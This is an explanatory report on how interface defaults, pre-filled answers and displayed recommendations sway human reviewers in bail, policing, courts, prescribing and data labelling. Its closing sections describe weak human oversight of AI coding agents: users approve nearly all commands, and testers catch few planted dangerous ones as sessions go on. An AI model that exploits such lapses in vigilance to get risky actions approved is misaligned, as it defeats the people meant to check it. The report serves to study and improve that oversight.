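# How interface defaults and displayed recommendations shift human reviewers' decisions

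## What reviewers see and how its influence is measured

Many organisations let software assess a case and leave the final decision to a person. Judges in parts of the United States receive a risk score before they decide on bail, Spanish police officers receive one when a woman reports a violent partner, and recruiters work from lists of applicants that software has ranked. The reviewer sees the score or recommendation on a screen or printed sheet and records a decision.

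The reviewer is the judge, caseworker, clinician or examiner who makes or confirms the recorded decision after seeing the software's output. The designer, who may be a vendor, an agency, a manager or a legislature, sets what the reviewer sees and how burdensome each choice is. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have run experiments on how far the designer's choices shift the reviewer's decisions. Their results depend a good deal on how they measure the shift.

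### One case, from prediction to recorded decision

The Public Safety Assessment is a tool that American courts use after an arrest, when a judge must decide whether to release someone before trial and on what conditions. *Pretrial Readiness*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts adopt the tool, reports that the foundation Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from records of 1.5 million cases, about half of them usable. The scoring rules are public, so anyone can score a hypothetical case by hand.

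Police arrest a 22-year-old man for a violent offence. He has another charge pending and one old conviction, for a non-violent misdemeanour. He has never missed a court date or been sentenced to incarceration. The tool predicts whether he will fail to appear in court, whether he will be arrested again before trial, and whether that will be for a violent offence. Under the points tables in the organisation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), he scores 2 points for failure to appear, based on the pending charge and the conviction. He scores 6 for a new arrest (3 for the pending charge, 2 for being under 23 and 1 for the misdemeanour) and 4 for a new violent arrest (2 for the present offence, 1 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction).

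These raw points are converted before the judge uses them. A conversion table turns the 2 points for failure to appear into a 3 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the 6 points for a new arrest into a 4 on a similar scale. Each result is a risk score, an estimate of how likely an event is in a given case. The third total becomes a "violence flag" if it is 4 or more. The flag is a risk band, a label for a range of scores, and 4 is the cut-off, the score at which the band changes. Without his old misdemeanour, the man would have 3 points in this total and no flag.

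How a risk assessment displays its predictions is a design choice. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) obliges courts using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to report the predictions for failure to appear and new arrest as scaled scores, to report the prediction for new violent arrest only as a flag, and never to merge the three into one score. The organisation's guide *Promoting Success* also recommends wording scores as chances of success. Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* follows that wording, so it can show a defendant as 81% likely to appear in court and 68% likely to stay free of arrest. It could have shown the same defendant, with equal accuracy, as 19% likely to miss court and 32% likely to be arrested. The percentages may not describe local people. Tuolumne County (2024) states that its chart uses figures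 from the places where researchers developed and validated the tool, until local data exist.

So far the judge has seen predictions but no recommendation, which is a displayed statement of what the reviewer should do. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research states explicitly that the assessment does not supply one. Each locality writes its own recommendations in a grid that matches every pair of scores to a level of supervision. A local policy team decides "everything about the grid's presentation", according to the organisation's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from the colour of each box to the release level inside it. The same predictions about our man therefore lead to very different recommendations in different places. The Calaveras grid puts him at Level 1, the lowest, before any separate rule about the violence flag. The City of New Orleans grid puts him at Risk Level 3 of 5,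 and the flag moves him up to 4. Under the Arizona Courts' procedure, the flag alone is enough for a recommendation of maximum conditions if the judge releases him, and nobody consults the grid.

Localities design the reports that judges see. A report can give the score, the band, the recommendation or all of them, before or after the judge has read the file. Some systems in other fields use a pre-filled decision, where the software enters its answer in the decision field and the reviewer may change it. A default is the outcome that takes effect if the reviewer does nothing. An override is a recorded decision that departs from the recommendation, and the designer may make overriding harder, for example by requiring a written reason. Some cases never reach a reviewer. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that, in recruitment software, no later stage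 can recover a qualified candidate whom the first search missed.

### Agreement and influence

The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the recorded decision matches the recommendation, is the easiest measure to count. Washington's Pretrial Services Agency lists judges' concurrence with its recommendations among its *Key Performance Indicators*. Spanish police use VioGén, which scores the risk that a woman will face repeated violence from a partner or former partner. Officers may raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic one in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Officials were still giving the same figure ten years later, in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The auditors at Eticas, in *Auditing the use of AI to assess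 risk. The case of Viogén*, took the figure to mean that an algorithm was making the decision.

They may be right, but the 95% agreement rate can't establish it, because it would be just as high if officers and software had reached the same view separately. The display's influence is the difference between decisions made with it and decisions made without it on the same kind of cases. Two imaginary offices and a real court illustrate this.

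| | Agreement with the tool on display | Agreement without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A (illustrative) | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| Office B (illustrative) | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Dane County, Wisconsin | 75.5% | 69.9% | 5.6 points |

The tool changes at least one decision in five in office B, while reviewers in office A would have decided almost every case the same way without it. An inspector who looked only at the first column would worry about office A instead.

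When one answer is much more common than the other, a reviewer and a tool will often agree even without any contact. Suppose each chooses "release" in 90% of cases and "detain" in the rest, at random and independently. Both will choose "release" in 81% of cases and "detain" in 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time.

The figures for Dane County come from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* A judge saw the assessment in 948 cases and did not see it in 943, and the researchers computed the recommendation for all of them. The difference of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, so the data are compatible with an influence of about 2 to 10 points. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2% of cases to 25.6%. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the use of cash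 bail rose from 43% to 52%; where it recommended release on a signature, the use of cash bail fell from 15% to 11%. Because these changes offset each other, a comparison of total bail rates would have missed them. The judge's misclassification rate stayed the same, so the influence did not improve accuracy.

### How far a number moves

Agreement suits yes-or-no decisions. When the reviewer's answer is itself a number, researchers usually report the weight on advice:

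weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their own estimate towards a recommendation. If a caseworker expects a claimant to need support for 30 weeks, the software then displays 50, and the caseworker settles on 36, the weight is (36 − 30) / (50 − 30), or 0.30. A weight of 0 means that the caseworker ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The measure comes from laboratory studies in which participants estimate, say, the distance between two cities, see someone else's estimate and revise their own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested it was poor, 37% when the description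 was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. If the two estimates are equally good and independent, it is sensible to move half-way, so people mostly take too little advice.

An average of 0.30 could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or that 30% of people copy it and the rest ignore it. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) examined over 100,000 observations from 49 studies and found that compromise was the most common response overall, although in some studies participants declined the advice more often than they compromised.

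An adviser's measured weight also depends on how the rounds are combined. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives a weight of 0.65 for a company's AI adviser when the researchers fit one weight to all rounds together, and 0.38 when they average within each participant first. The company's AI has the greatest weight of three advisers by the first method and the least by the second. Least squares fitting counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the first guess. If someone moves 1 unit toward advice 10 units away in one round and 80 units toward advice 100 units away in another, the mean of the two ratios is 0.45 and the fitted weight is 0.79.

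The formula also needs the reviewer's initial answer, which many offices never ask for. If a reviewer sees the software's number first, it may pull their judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring, and there is no initial answer to subtract.

### Telling cases apart and saying yes

Neither measure shows whether a display makes reviewers better at their work or merely readier to say yes. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the hit rate, the share of true cases to which the reviewer says yes, and F the false alarm rate, the share of false cases to which the reviewer also says yes. Z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that Z(0.50) is 0 and Z(0.80) is 0.84. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the two formulas as

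d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Sensitivity, d', measures how well the reviewer tells true cases from false ones. The threshold, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer requires before saying yes. A negative c means a low threshold.

If a fraud examiner has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.20, d' is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68, and c is 0. If a change of screen raises the hit rate to 0.90 and the false alarm rate to 0.34, d' is 1.28 + 0.41, or 1.69, and c is −0.43. The examiner distinguishes fraud from honesty no better than before and accuses people on less evidence. Among 1,000 claims of which 100 are fraudulent, the examiner catches 10 more frauds with the new screen and puts 126 more honest claimants under suspicion. Benk and Miller used these measures because displayed recommendations lowered their participants' thresholds while overall accuracy stayed about level.

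Both formulas require the truth about each case, which the decision itself can make impossible to observe. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomly choosing which cases get the display partly solves this problem. Researchers can count one kind of error, releasing a person who then offends, but cannot directly count the other, imposing bail on someone harmless. The number of errors of the second kind equals the number of harmless people in the pool minus the number of harmless people the judge released. The number in the pool is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same on average in cases with and without the display, so it cancels when researchers subtract one error rate from the other. They can therefore estimate how much the display changed the judge's errors without knowing the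 error rate in either group.

### Three ways to find the missing comparison

Measuring a display's influence requires knowing what reviewers would have done without it. The most direct way to find out is to randomise which cases or reviewers get the display, so that any systematic difference in decisions must come from the display.

Courts and agencies seldom allow randomized experiments, so researchers look for natural ones. A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a place that adopts a tool with the change over the same period in a place that does not. If detention falls from 40% to 30% in a county that adopts the tool and from 42% to 38% in one that does not, the estimated effect is a reduction of 6 percentage points, the first county's 10-point drop minus the 4 points that would probably have occurred anyway. The method assumes that both counties would otherwise have followed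 the same trend, and its estimate includes the effects of anything else introduced with the tool, such as training or a new statute.

A regression discontinuity study compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, but the reviewer sees a different band or recommendation for each, so a jump in decisions at the cut-off measures the effect of the label. The estimate holds for cases near the cut-off, and it does not measure the effect of having the tool, since the reviewer has it on both sides. The method also needs a fine-grained score. The violence flag is a poor example because the difference between 3 and 4 points can be as large as an extra conviction. Ben-Michael and colleagues list several studies that rely on cut-offs or on staggered adoption, including Alex Albright's 2019 work on Kentucky bail decisions.

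### A randomised trial: default judgments in Los Angeles

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a clean example of the first design, a trial run with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. In law, a default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. Each year, court staff receive up to 30,000 requests for these judgments in debt collection cases, and they have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first.

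Their Default Assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reads the filings and displays "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" for each requirement, with a short explanation and quotations linked to the original pages. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to separate rooms. Both groups saw the same requirements, files and ten-minute countdown for each case. Only one group saw the recommendations, the citations and two details of the debt that the software had picked out.

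Students with the assistant got 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements right, a relative gain of 6.0% on a base of about 88%. They also took 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. Both differences are far larger than chance would produce. Their confidence rose by 2.2 points out of 100, which could be chance. The gains were greatest on requirements that involved searching through pages. Errors on the balance of the debt fell by 62%, and errors on the date of last payment fell by 47%.

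The signal detection formulas can also be applied to this trial. A hit here is the correct rejection of a filing with one of the 44 lesser, correctable defects. The unaided students caught 86% of these and wrongly rejected 31% of sound filings, while the aided students caught 89% and wrongly rejected 18%. d' is therefore about 1.6 without the assistant and 2.1 with it, and c rises from −0.29 to −0.16. With the assistant, these students were better at telling bad filings from good, and the display did not make them more inclined to reject.

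The study found some automation bias, which means following an automated output instead of checking the evidence. In a few cases across the requirements, aided students accepted a wrong recommendation where unaided students had got the answer right. Aided students still caught most of the software's errors, and accepting correct recommendations helped them more than accepting wrong ones hurt them. They were slightly more accurate than the software alone on six of the seven requirements, though the researchers could not rule out chance.

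The trial displayed the recommendation, explanation and citations together, so its results don't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the quoted evidence, which a student might have used just as well without any verdict. The unaided branch also didn't reflect the court's present practice. Those students had an explicit checklist and ten minutes, and they rejected 73% of the filings with the gravest defects, whereas the court had rejected none of the six such filings in a sample of 92. When the ten minutes ran out, the website by default recorded every unfinished requirement as satisfied. This rule affected slower students more, and they were more often in the unaided branch. Since most requirements were satisfied, the default usually would have given the right answer, but it would have been wrong for any unfinished requirement that had a defect.

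### How a trial changes the reviewers it studies

Researchers usually assume that randomisation does not affect a reviewer's general readiness to listen to the tool. Raji and Liu (2025) question this in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. In their model, a judge has a decision in mind for each case. They measure responsiveness as the probability that the judge follows the tool when it recommends something else, and this probability depends on the cases the judge has already seen.

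They propose three influences, all under the experimenter's control. Judges may respond more to the tool when they see it in a larger share of cases, because people like to work by one consistent method. They may respond less when a low cut-off produces many high-risk warnings, because they can act on only so many. They may also respond less after seeing the tool make mistakes. With all three influences, the display in one case alters the decision in the next, which violates the standard assumption that cases in a trial do not affect one another.

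In an invented example, a tool would require cash bail in 30 more cases out of every 100 than the judge would. The judge initially follows the tool in 20% of disagreements, and this share rises by up to 40 points as the tool appears in more cases. If the tool appears in every case, the judge follows it 60% of the time and bail rises by 18 points. If a trial displays it in a random half of cases, the judge follows it 40% of the time and the trial measures a rise of only 12 points. Under the second influence, fatigue with warnings, the half-and-half trial overestimates the effect. Raji and Liu propose randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the tool and others never do.

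Raji and Liu tested the idea by simulation on the Dane County data. Changing how cases with a displayed score were divided among the simulated judges altered the measured effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The measured effect shrank when the tool was less accurate, and when its cut-off was lowered so that it recommended detention more often. The simulations assume how judges respond to the tool, so they show that the bias could be large but not that real judges respond that way. An earlier analysis of the same trial had found no significant spillover from one case to the next. Raji and Liu reply that its test reshuffled the order of cases but kept the share with a displayed score constant, so it could not have detected the effect they describe.

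In the Los Angeles trial, each student either always had the assistant or never had it, which matches what would happen if the court adopted it for everyone. In the Dane County trial, one judge saw the score in alternate cases. For a court that displayed the score in every case, the trial's 5.6-point figure may therefore understate the influence if exposure matters most, or overstate it if judges tire of warnings.

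## Pre-filled decisions and default options

The time-limit rule in the Los Angeles trial was a default in the strict sense because it took effect without any action from the student. Office software more often pre-fills the decision field, so the reviewer still has to submit an answer but can do so without reading anything else.

Suppose a caseworker opens a claim for housing support and finds the decision field pre-filled with "Refuse". She may leave it because changing it takes effort. She would have to open a menu, find the right code and, in some systems, type a reason. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested a requirement to type a reason with students choosing among AI writing suggestions. The caseworker may also take the entry as advice from the agency, or from a program that has processed thousands of claims. Finally, the entry may become her reference point, so that refusing feels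 like leaving things alone and approving feels like a change she will have to answer for. Because people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, a wrong approval may trouble her more than a wrong refusal she left in place.

A pre-filled answer can sway reviewers because changing it takes effort, because they read it as advice, or because it gives them a reference point. A designer who wants reviewers to think for themselves needs to know which of these is influencing them. A quicker menu reduces the effort but leaves the implied advice in place. A note that the software enters the most common answer in every case weakens the advice but doesn't make the menu any faster. An empty field removes the reference point, though the advice remains if the software's answer appears elsewhere on the screen.

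### Defaults among the general public

The best-known evidence concerns people choosing for themselves. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked participants whether they would be organ donors, and Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied new employees' enrolment in a retirement plan. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) gives figures from both studies. In the organ donation study, 82% chose to donate when donation was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. Compared with having no default, the donation default raised the share of donors by 3 points and the non-donation default lowered it by 37, so the non-donation default accounted for nearly all of the 40-point gap. In the retirement study, 86% of new employees joined when enrolment was the default and 50% when it was not. That gap can't be divided in the same way without a group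 that had to choose.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, defaults shifted decisions toward the pre-selected option by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If half of people would pick an option unprompted, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 75%. The results varied widely, and some studies found no significant effect. Defaults had larger effects when people could read them as advice or as the status quo, which suggests that the effort of changing them is only part of the explanation.

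Average effects pooled from published studies may be too high, because journals prefer striking results and researchers leave disappointing ones unpublished. The debate about this has mostly been about nudges in general, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a correction for missing results, and the average fell to 0.04.

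The title of Maier and colleagues' paper, "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias", fits defaults less well than it fits other nudges. Defaults are among the nudges that change the structure of a choice. The average effect for this group, corrected for publication bias, was 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and the data were about equally compatible with an average effect and with none. When the analysis kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. For nudges that only supply information, the evidence clearly pointed to an average effect of zero.

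A second dispute began with *RCTs to Scale* (2020), for which DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete records of two American government teams that test nudges. Across 126 trials with over 23 million people, the average nudge raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. The 2022 journal version of *RCTs to Scale* attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication. Readers often cite this comparison as evidence against defaults, but the main analysis excludes default changes. The government teams had included them in just one trial, since institutional constraints mostly ruled them out, and DellaVigna and Linos remark that defaults tend to have larger effects.

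Later work has not settled the average effect of nudges. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging? 43* (2026) attributes the near-zero result to an assumption that true effects spread symmetrically around their mean. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, a symmetrical model implies that researchers obtained many negative results and never published them. The same data would also appear if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Without the assumption, the positive effects average 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. The research blog Data Colada had already objected that one average over such different interventions means little, and Maier and colleagues agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the variation was an important issue. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively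 mitigate climate change*, adjusted another set of studies for publication bias and again found no evidence of an effect.

Defaults probably shift choices in many settings, but the effect in a new setting will probably be smaller than 0.68. These averages don't describe reviewers very closely, because reviewers decide for someone else rather than living with the result themselves, as an employee who stays in a pension plan does.

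### Default quantities on prescribers' screens

American doctors order drugs through electronic health records, and whoever configures the order form can pre-fill the number of tablets. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* reports a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigned displays to whole clinics instead of individual patients. It covered 36 sites, 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients who received a new prescription for opioid painkillers. Where the default was 10 tablets, prescribers initially ordered significantly fewer tablets, and patients did not use health services significantly more afterwards.

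The total opioid dose that patients received over 30 days did not differ significantly between the two groups, though the researchers suggest that the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. The default changed the number on the first prescription, which is the decision a reviewer records, but it may have had much less effect on the patient's treatment over the month.

Two emergency departments instead removed their opioid prescribing defaults, and opioid prescribing fell in both. Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018), in *By Default*, compared prescribing before and after a department with 58,000 annual visits removed its default of 20 tablets. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, compared the four months before another department's removal with the four months after. Neither study had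 a comparison department, and doctors might have prescribed less anyway because opioids were under growing scrutiny. Johnson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*, evaluated a reduction that the hospital announced to its staff, so their data combine the effects of the lower default and the announcement.

Among prescribing defaults, the largest change came from one that doctors had little reason to resist. The University of Pennsylvania's health system changed its order form so that patients would receive the cheaper generic equivalent of a brand-name drug unless the doctor ticked a box. Patel and colleagues reported in 2016 that generic prescribing rose from about 75% to 98%. Most doctors who had been ordering the brand were presumably typing a familiar name and had no objection to the generic. Doctors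 are more likely to disagree with a default opioid quantity, because choosing one involves judging how much pain a patient will have.

### Annotators who correct AI-filled answers

Organisations that label large volumes of documents increasingly let an AI model fill in the answers and pay annotators to correct them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 online workers that compared showing suggested labels as text with marking them on the answer form. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 quotations from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. A control group saw only the quotations. Two other groups also saw a line of text with labels suggested by the language model GPT-4, and one of these groups was told that the labels came from AI. A fourth group saw the suggested labels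 already highlighted on the answer form.

The majority verdict of five annotators overlapped with GPT-4's labels by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them, depending on the format. Unanimous agreement with the model's labels rose from 8% to at least 28% in every format, and to 38% when the labels were highlighted. Plain-text suggestions therefore produced most of the change, and highlighting added at most 10 points.

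Saving effort can't explain much of the suggestions' influence. Annotators took 54 seconds per quotation without help, 66 seconds with highlighted labels and about 78 with text suggestions. Some of the extra time went to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, but annotators weren't rushing. They seem to have read the suggestions and believed them, as the implied advice explanation would predict. The suggestions also changed the findings that an analyst would draw from the labels. The theme "Basing decisions on data" was among the rarest in the control group, with 4 quotations, but had 19 when annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. GPT-4's score, a measure of match from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against labels that its suggestions had influenced. To avoid such an effect, the project in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) reveals the model's labels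 only after annotators have given their own.

Reasonable people could disagree about the label in Schroeder and colleagues' task, but *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with right answers. It asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, although the researchers had planted the errors. The researchers varied three things at random. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and the other half only had to mark it. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Half of the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

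Workers who had to type the value corrected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer figures that were right. The early errors and the bonus made no meaningful difference. In signal detection terms, the typing requirement made workers need more evidence before saying "wrong", and there's little sign that it made them worse at telling good figures from bad. Raw accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical model. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors. Whether the requirement does harm depends on whether a missed error is worse than a needless correction, which in a benefits office it often would be.

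Whether workers caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on any feature of the screen. They caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the counting rules printed at the bottom of the screen. Workers who had expressed more scepticism about AI a week earlier were more accurate, mostly because they missed fewer errors. Everyone in this experiment saw a filled-in figure, so it measures the effect of making corrections more laborious but can't show how the same people would have done with an empty field.

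### Pre-filling a risk prediction

Reviewers can read the number a risk assessment produces, so pre-filling their answer is an extra step. Green and Chen tested pre-filling alongside other ways of presenting the number in their 2019 paper *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They built one assessment from the records of 47,141 American defendants released before trial, to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. They built another from 206,913 loans, to predict which borrowers would fail to repay. Both were about as accurate as tools in real use.

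The participants were 1,156 online workers for the defendants and 732 for the loans. Each read 40 short profiles and estimated the risk on a scale from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10. They earned $2 and up to $2 more for accuracy, according to this score for each case:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who predicts a 20% chance of default for a borrower who repays scores 1 − 0.04, or 0.96. A prediction of 50% always scores 0.75. Green and Chen randomly assigned participants to six conditions.

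| Condition | What participants saw | Average score, defendants | Average score, loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score displayed | The profile and the assessment's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Pre-filled | The same, with the prediction already selected as the answer | No significant difference from score displayed | No significant difference from score displayed |
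| Explanation | The same as score displayed, with the factors that raised or lowered the prediction | No significant difference from score displayed | No significant difference from score displayed |
| Update | The profile, then the prediction after a first answer, then a second answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Feedback | The same as score displayed, with the true outcome after each answer | 0.751 | 0.779 |
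| The assessment alone | | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The scores are less impressive than they look. About 32% of the sampled defendants missed court or were arrested again, so a participant who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78. Participants who did not see the prediction scored no better than someone who answered 50% every time, and those who saw it still scored slightly lower than someone who always answered 30%.

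Pre-filling made no detectable difference to accuracy, probably because the comparison group already saw the prediction on the screen and reviewers could change the filled bubble with one click. Pre-filling could add only a reference point, which apparently had little effect in this task. The result agrees with Schroeder and colleagues' finding that a plain-text suggestion produces most of the effect. It doesn't show that a pre-filled answer is harmless compared with an empty field and no prediction, because in that case the default also introduces the advice. It also doesn't cover forms that make answers slow to change.

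Only the Update condition scored higher than the plain display in both settings. Part of its advantage appeared in participants' first answers, before they saw the prediction for that case. Those answers averaged 0.772 for defendants, against 0.750 at baseline, so people seem to have learned from the predictions on earlier cases. The Feedback condition scored worst. Its participants matched the assessment in 42.9% of first predictions about defendants and in about 26% of later ones. Every outcome they saw was a yes or a no, so many began to answer 0% or 100%, which lowers the score sharply when the answer is wrong.

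Green and Chen also tested whether participants relied on the assessment more when it was right. They did so only in the loan task, and only when shown explanations. When loan predictions were pre-filled, more confident participants did worse, and those who rated the algorithm more highly had seen less accurate predictions from it.

The displayed number also affected estimates differently by race. When the assessment predicted a higher risk than unaided participants did, the plain display moved estimates half of the way towards the assessment for black defendants and 12% of the way for white ones. Pre-filled answers produced a gap in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. However, participants who saw pre-filled answers deviated from the assessment upwards for black defendants and downwards for white ones, and this difference was significant. The Update condition had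 the smallest gaps on both measures. The participants were members of the public paid a few dollars, so judges or loan officers may behave differently.

### When checking is worth the trouble

A reviewer who accepts a pre-filled answer without looking may be making a reasonable choice. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the reviewer's own loss from passing an error and k the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

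p × L > k

Suppose the software is wrong in 3% of cases, the reviewer loses 30 minutes when an error comes back, and a check takes 2 minutes. Checking saves an expected 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 minutes, less than the 2 minutes it takes, so the reviewer accepts the answer without checking. The reviewer would start to check if the error rate rose above 6.7%, or if the time lost per error rose above 67 minutes. A designer could also change the result by making checks faster. If the screen put the relevant page beside each answer and a check took 30 seconds, checking would save more time than it took (0.9 minutes against 0.5).

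The formula holds only if a check always finds the error. If a check finds only a share d of errors, the condition becomes p × d × L > k. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers caught 31% of the errors that broke a counting rule. If d is 0.31, the software would have to be wrong in about 22% of cases before a two-minute check was worthwhile. Errors that are hard to see are therefore more likely to go uncorrected, both because people miss them when they check and because people have less reason to check.

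Changing a pre-filled answer takes time, c. A reviewer who has checked the answer and puts the chance of an error at q will change it only if q × L exceeds c, where L is the time lost to a missed error. If a missed error wastes 3 minutes and typing a new value takes 1, the reviewer needs to be more than one-third sure that the answer is wrong. Below that level, the reviewer makes no correction, whether or not one is justified. Beck and colleagues found this pattern.

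In 2023, Callaway and colleagues built a laboratory game with the same structure, which *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) used to test AI agents. Players choose among baskets of prizes and pay 2 points for each hidden cell they reveal. In half of the games, they can first accept a default basket, the one with the most prizes. This basket is the best choice if all prizes are worth the same, but players have to spend points to find out whether they are.

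### Approving an AI agent's commands

People who supervise AI agents face this calculation many times an hour. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asks the user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. The default is technically refusal, because nothing happens until the user approves, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. Users often avoid the requests by letting the tool approve everything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users do this in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience.

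These are agreement rates, and careful users would also approve nearly all commands because most are harmless. Plans give a more informative comparison, since users reject 39% of those that Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan commits them to a long piece of work and is likely to differ from what they wanted, so p × L is large, while a single command in the middle of a project rarely seems worth stopping to check.

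Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers to measure vigilance directly. Partway through each session, the study replaced one on-screen request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and people guarding their own projects would probably catch more. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

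Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Where the model fails

The decline over a session could come from tiredness, but the model can also produce it. A user has to estimate p, the chance that a command is bad, from experience. One simple rule adds one imaginary error and one imaginary safe case to the record, giving an estimate of 14% after 5 safe commands and 2% after 50. Suppose reading a command takes 10 seconds and a bad one wastes 5 minutes. Reading stops being worthwhile when the estimate falls below 3.3%, after 29 safe commands. But this treats L, the loss from a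 bad command, as one typical value. If a rare command can destroy eight hours of work, the threshold is 0.035%, and the user should still be reading after a thousand safe commands.

Using an average p creates a similar problem. Suppose the overall error rate is 3%, but nine-tenths of cases have a 1% chance of error and one-tenth have a 21% chance. Checking only the risky tenth is worthwhile, since 0.21 × 30 is 6.3 minutes and a check takes 2, and it could find 70% of all errors. If the filled field looks the same in every case, reviewers have no reason to pick out that tenth. Even reviewers who try may fail, judging by Green and Chen's participants, who mostly relied on good and bad predictions alike.

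Beck and colleagues' experiment is a fair test, and the results only partly support the model. Three wrong figures at the start should have raised the workers' estimate of p, and the bonus should have raised L, but neither changed how they worked. The bonus may have had no effect because it was small and most workers had little hope of winning it, but it is difficult to explain why workers who had just seen three errors in a row checked no more closely than those who had seen none.

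The model also leaves out persuasion. In it, a reviewer either checks or accepts, and an answer is either right or wrong. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators spent longer on each quotation when they had suggestions and still moved towards GPT-4's labels, in a task where many labels were matters of interpretation. Making checking easier would have helped them little, because they were already examining the quotations.

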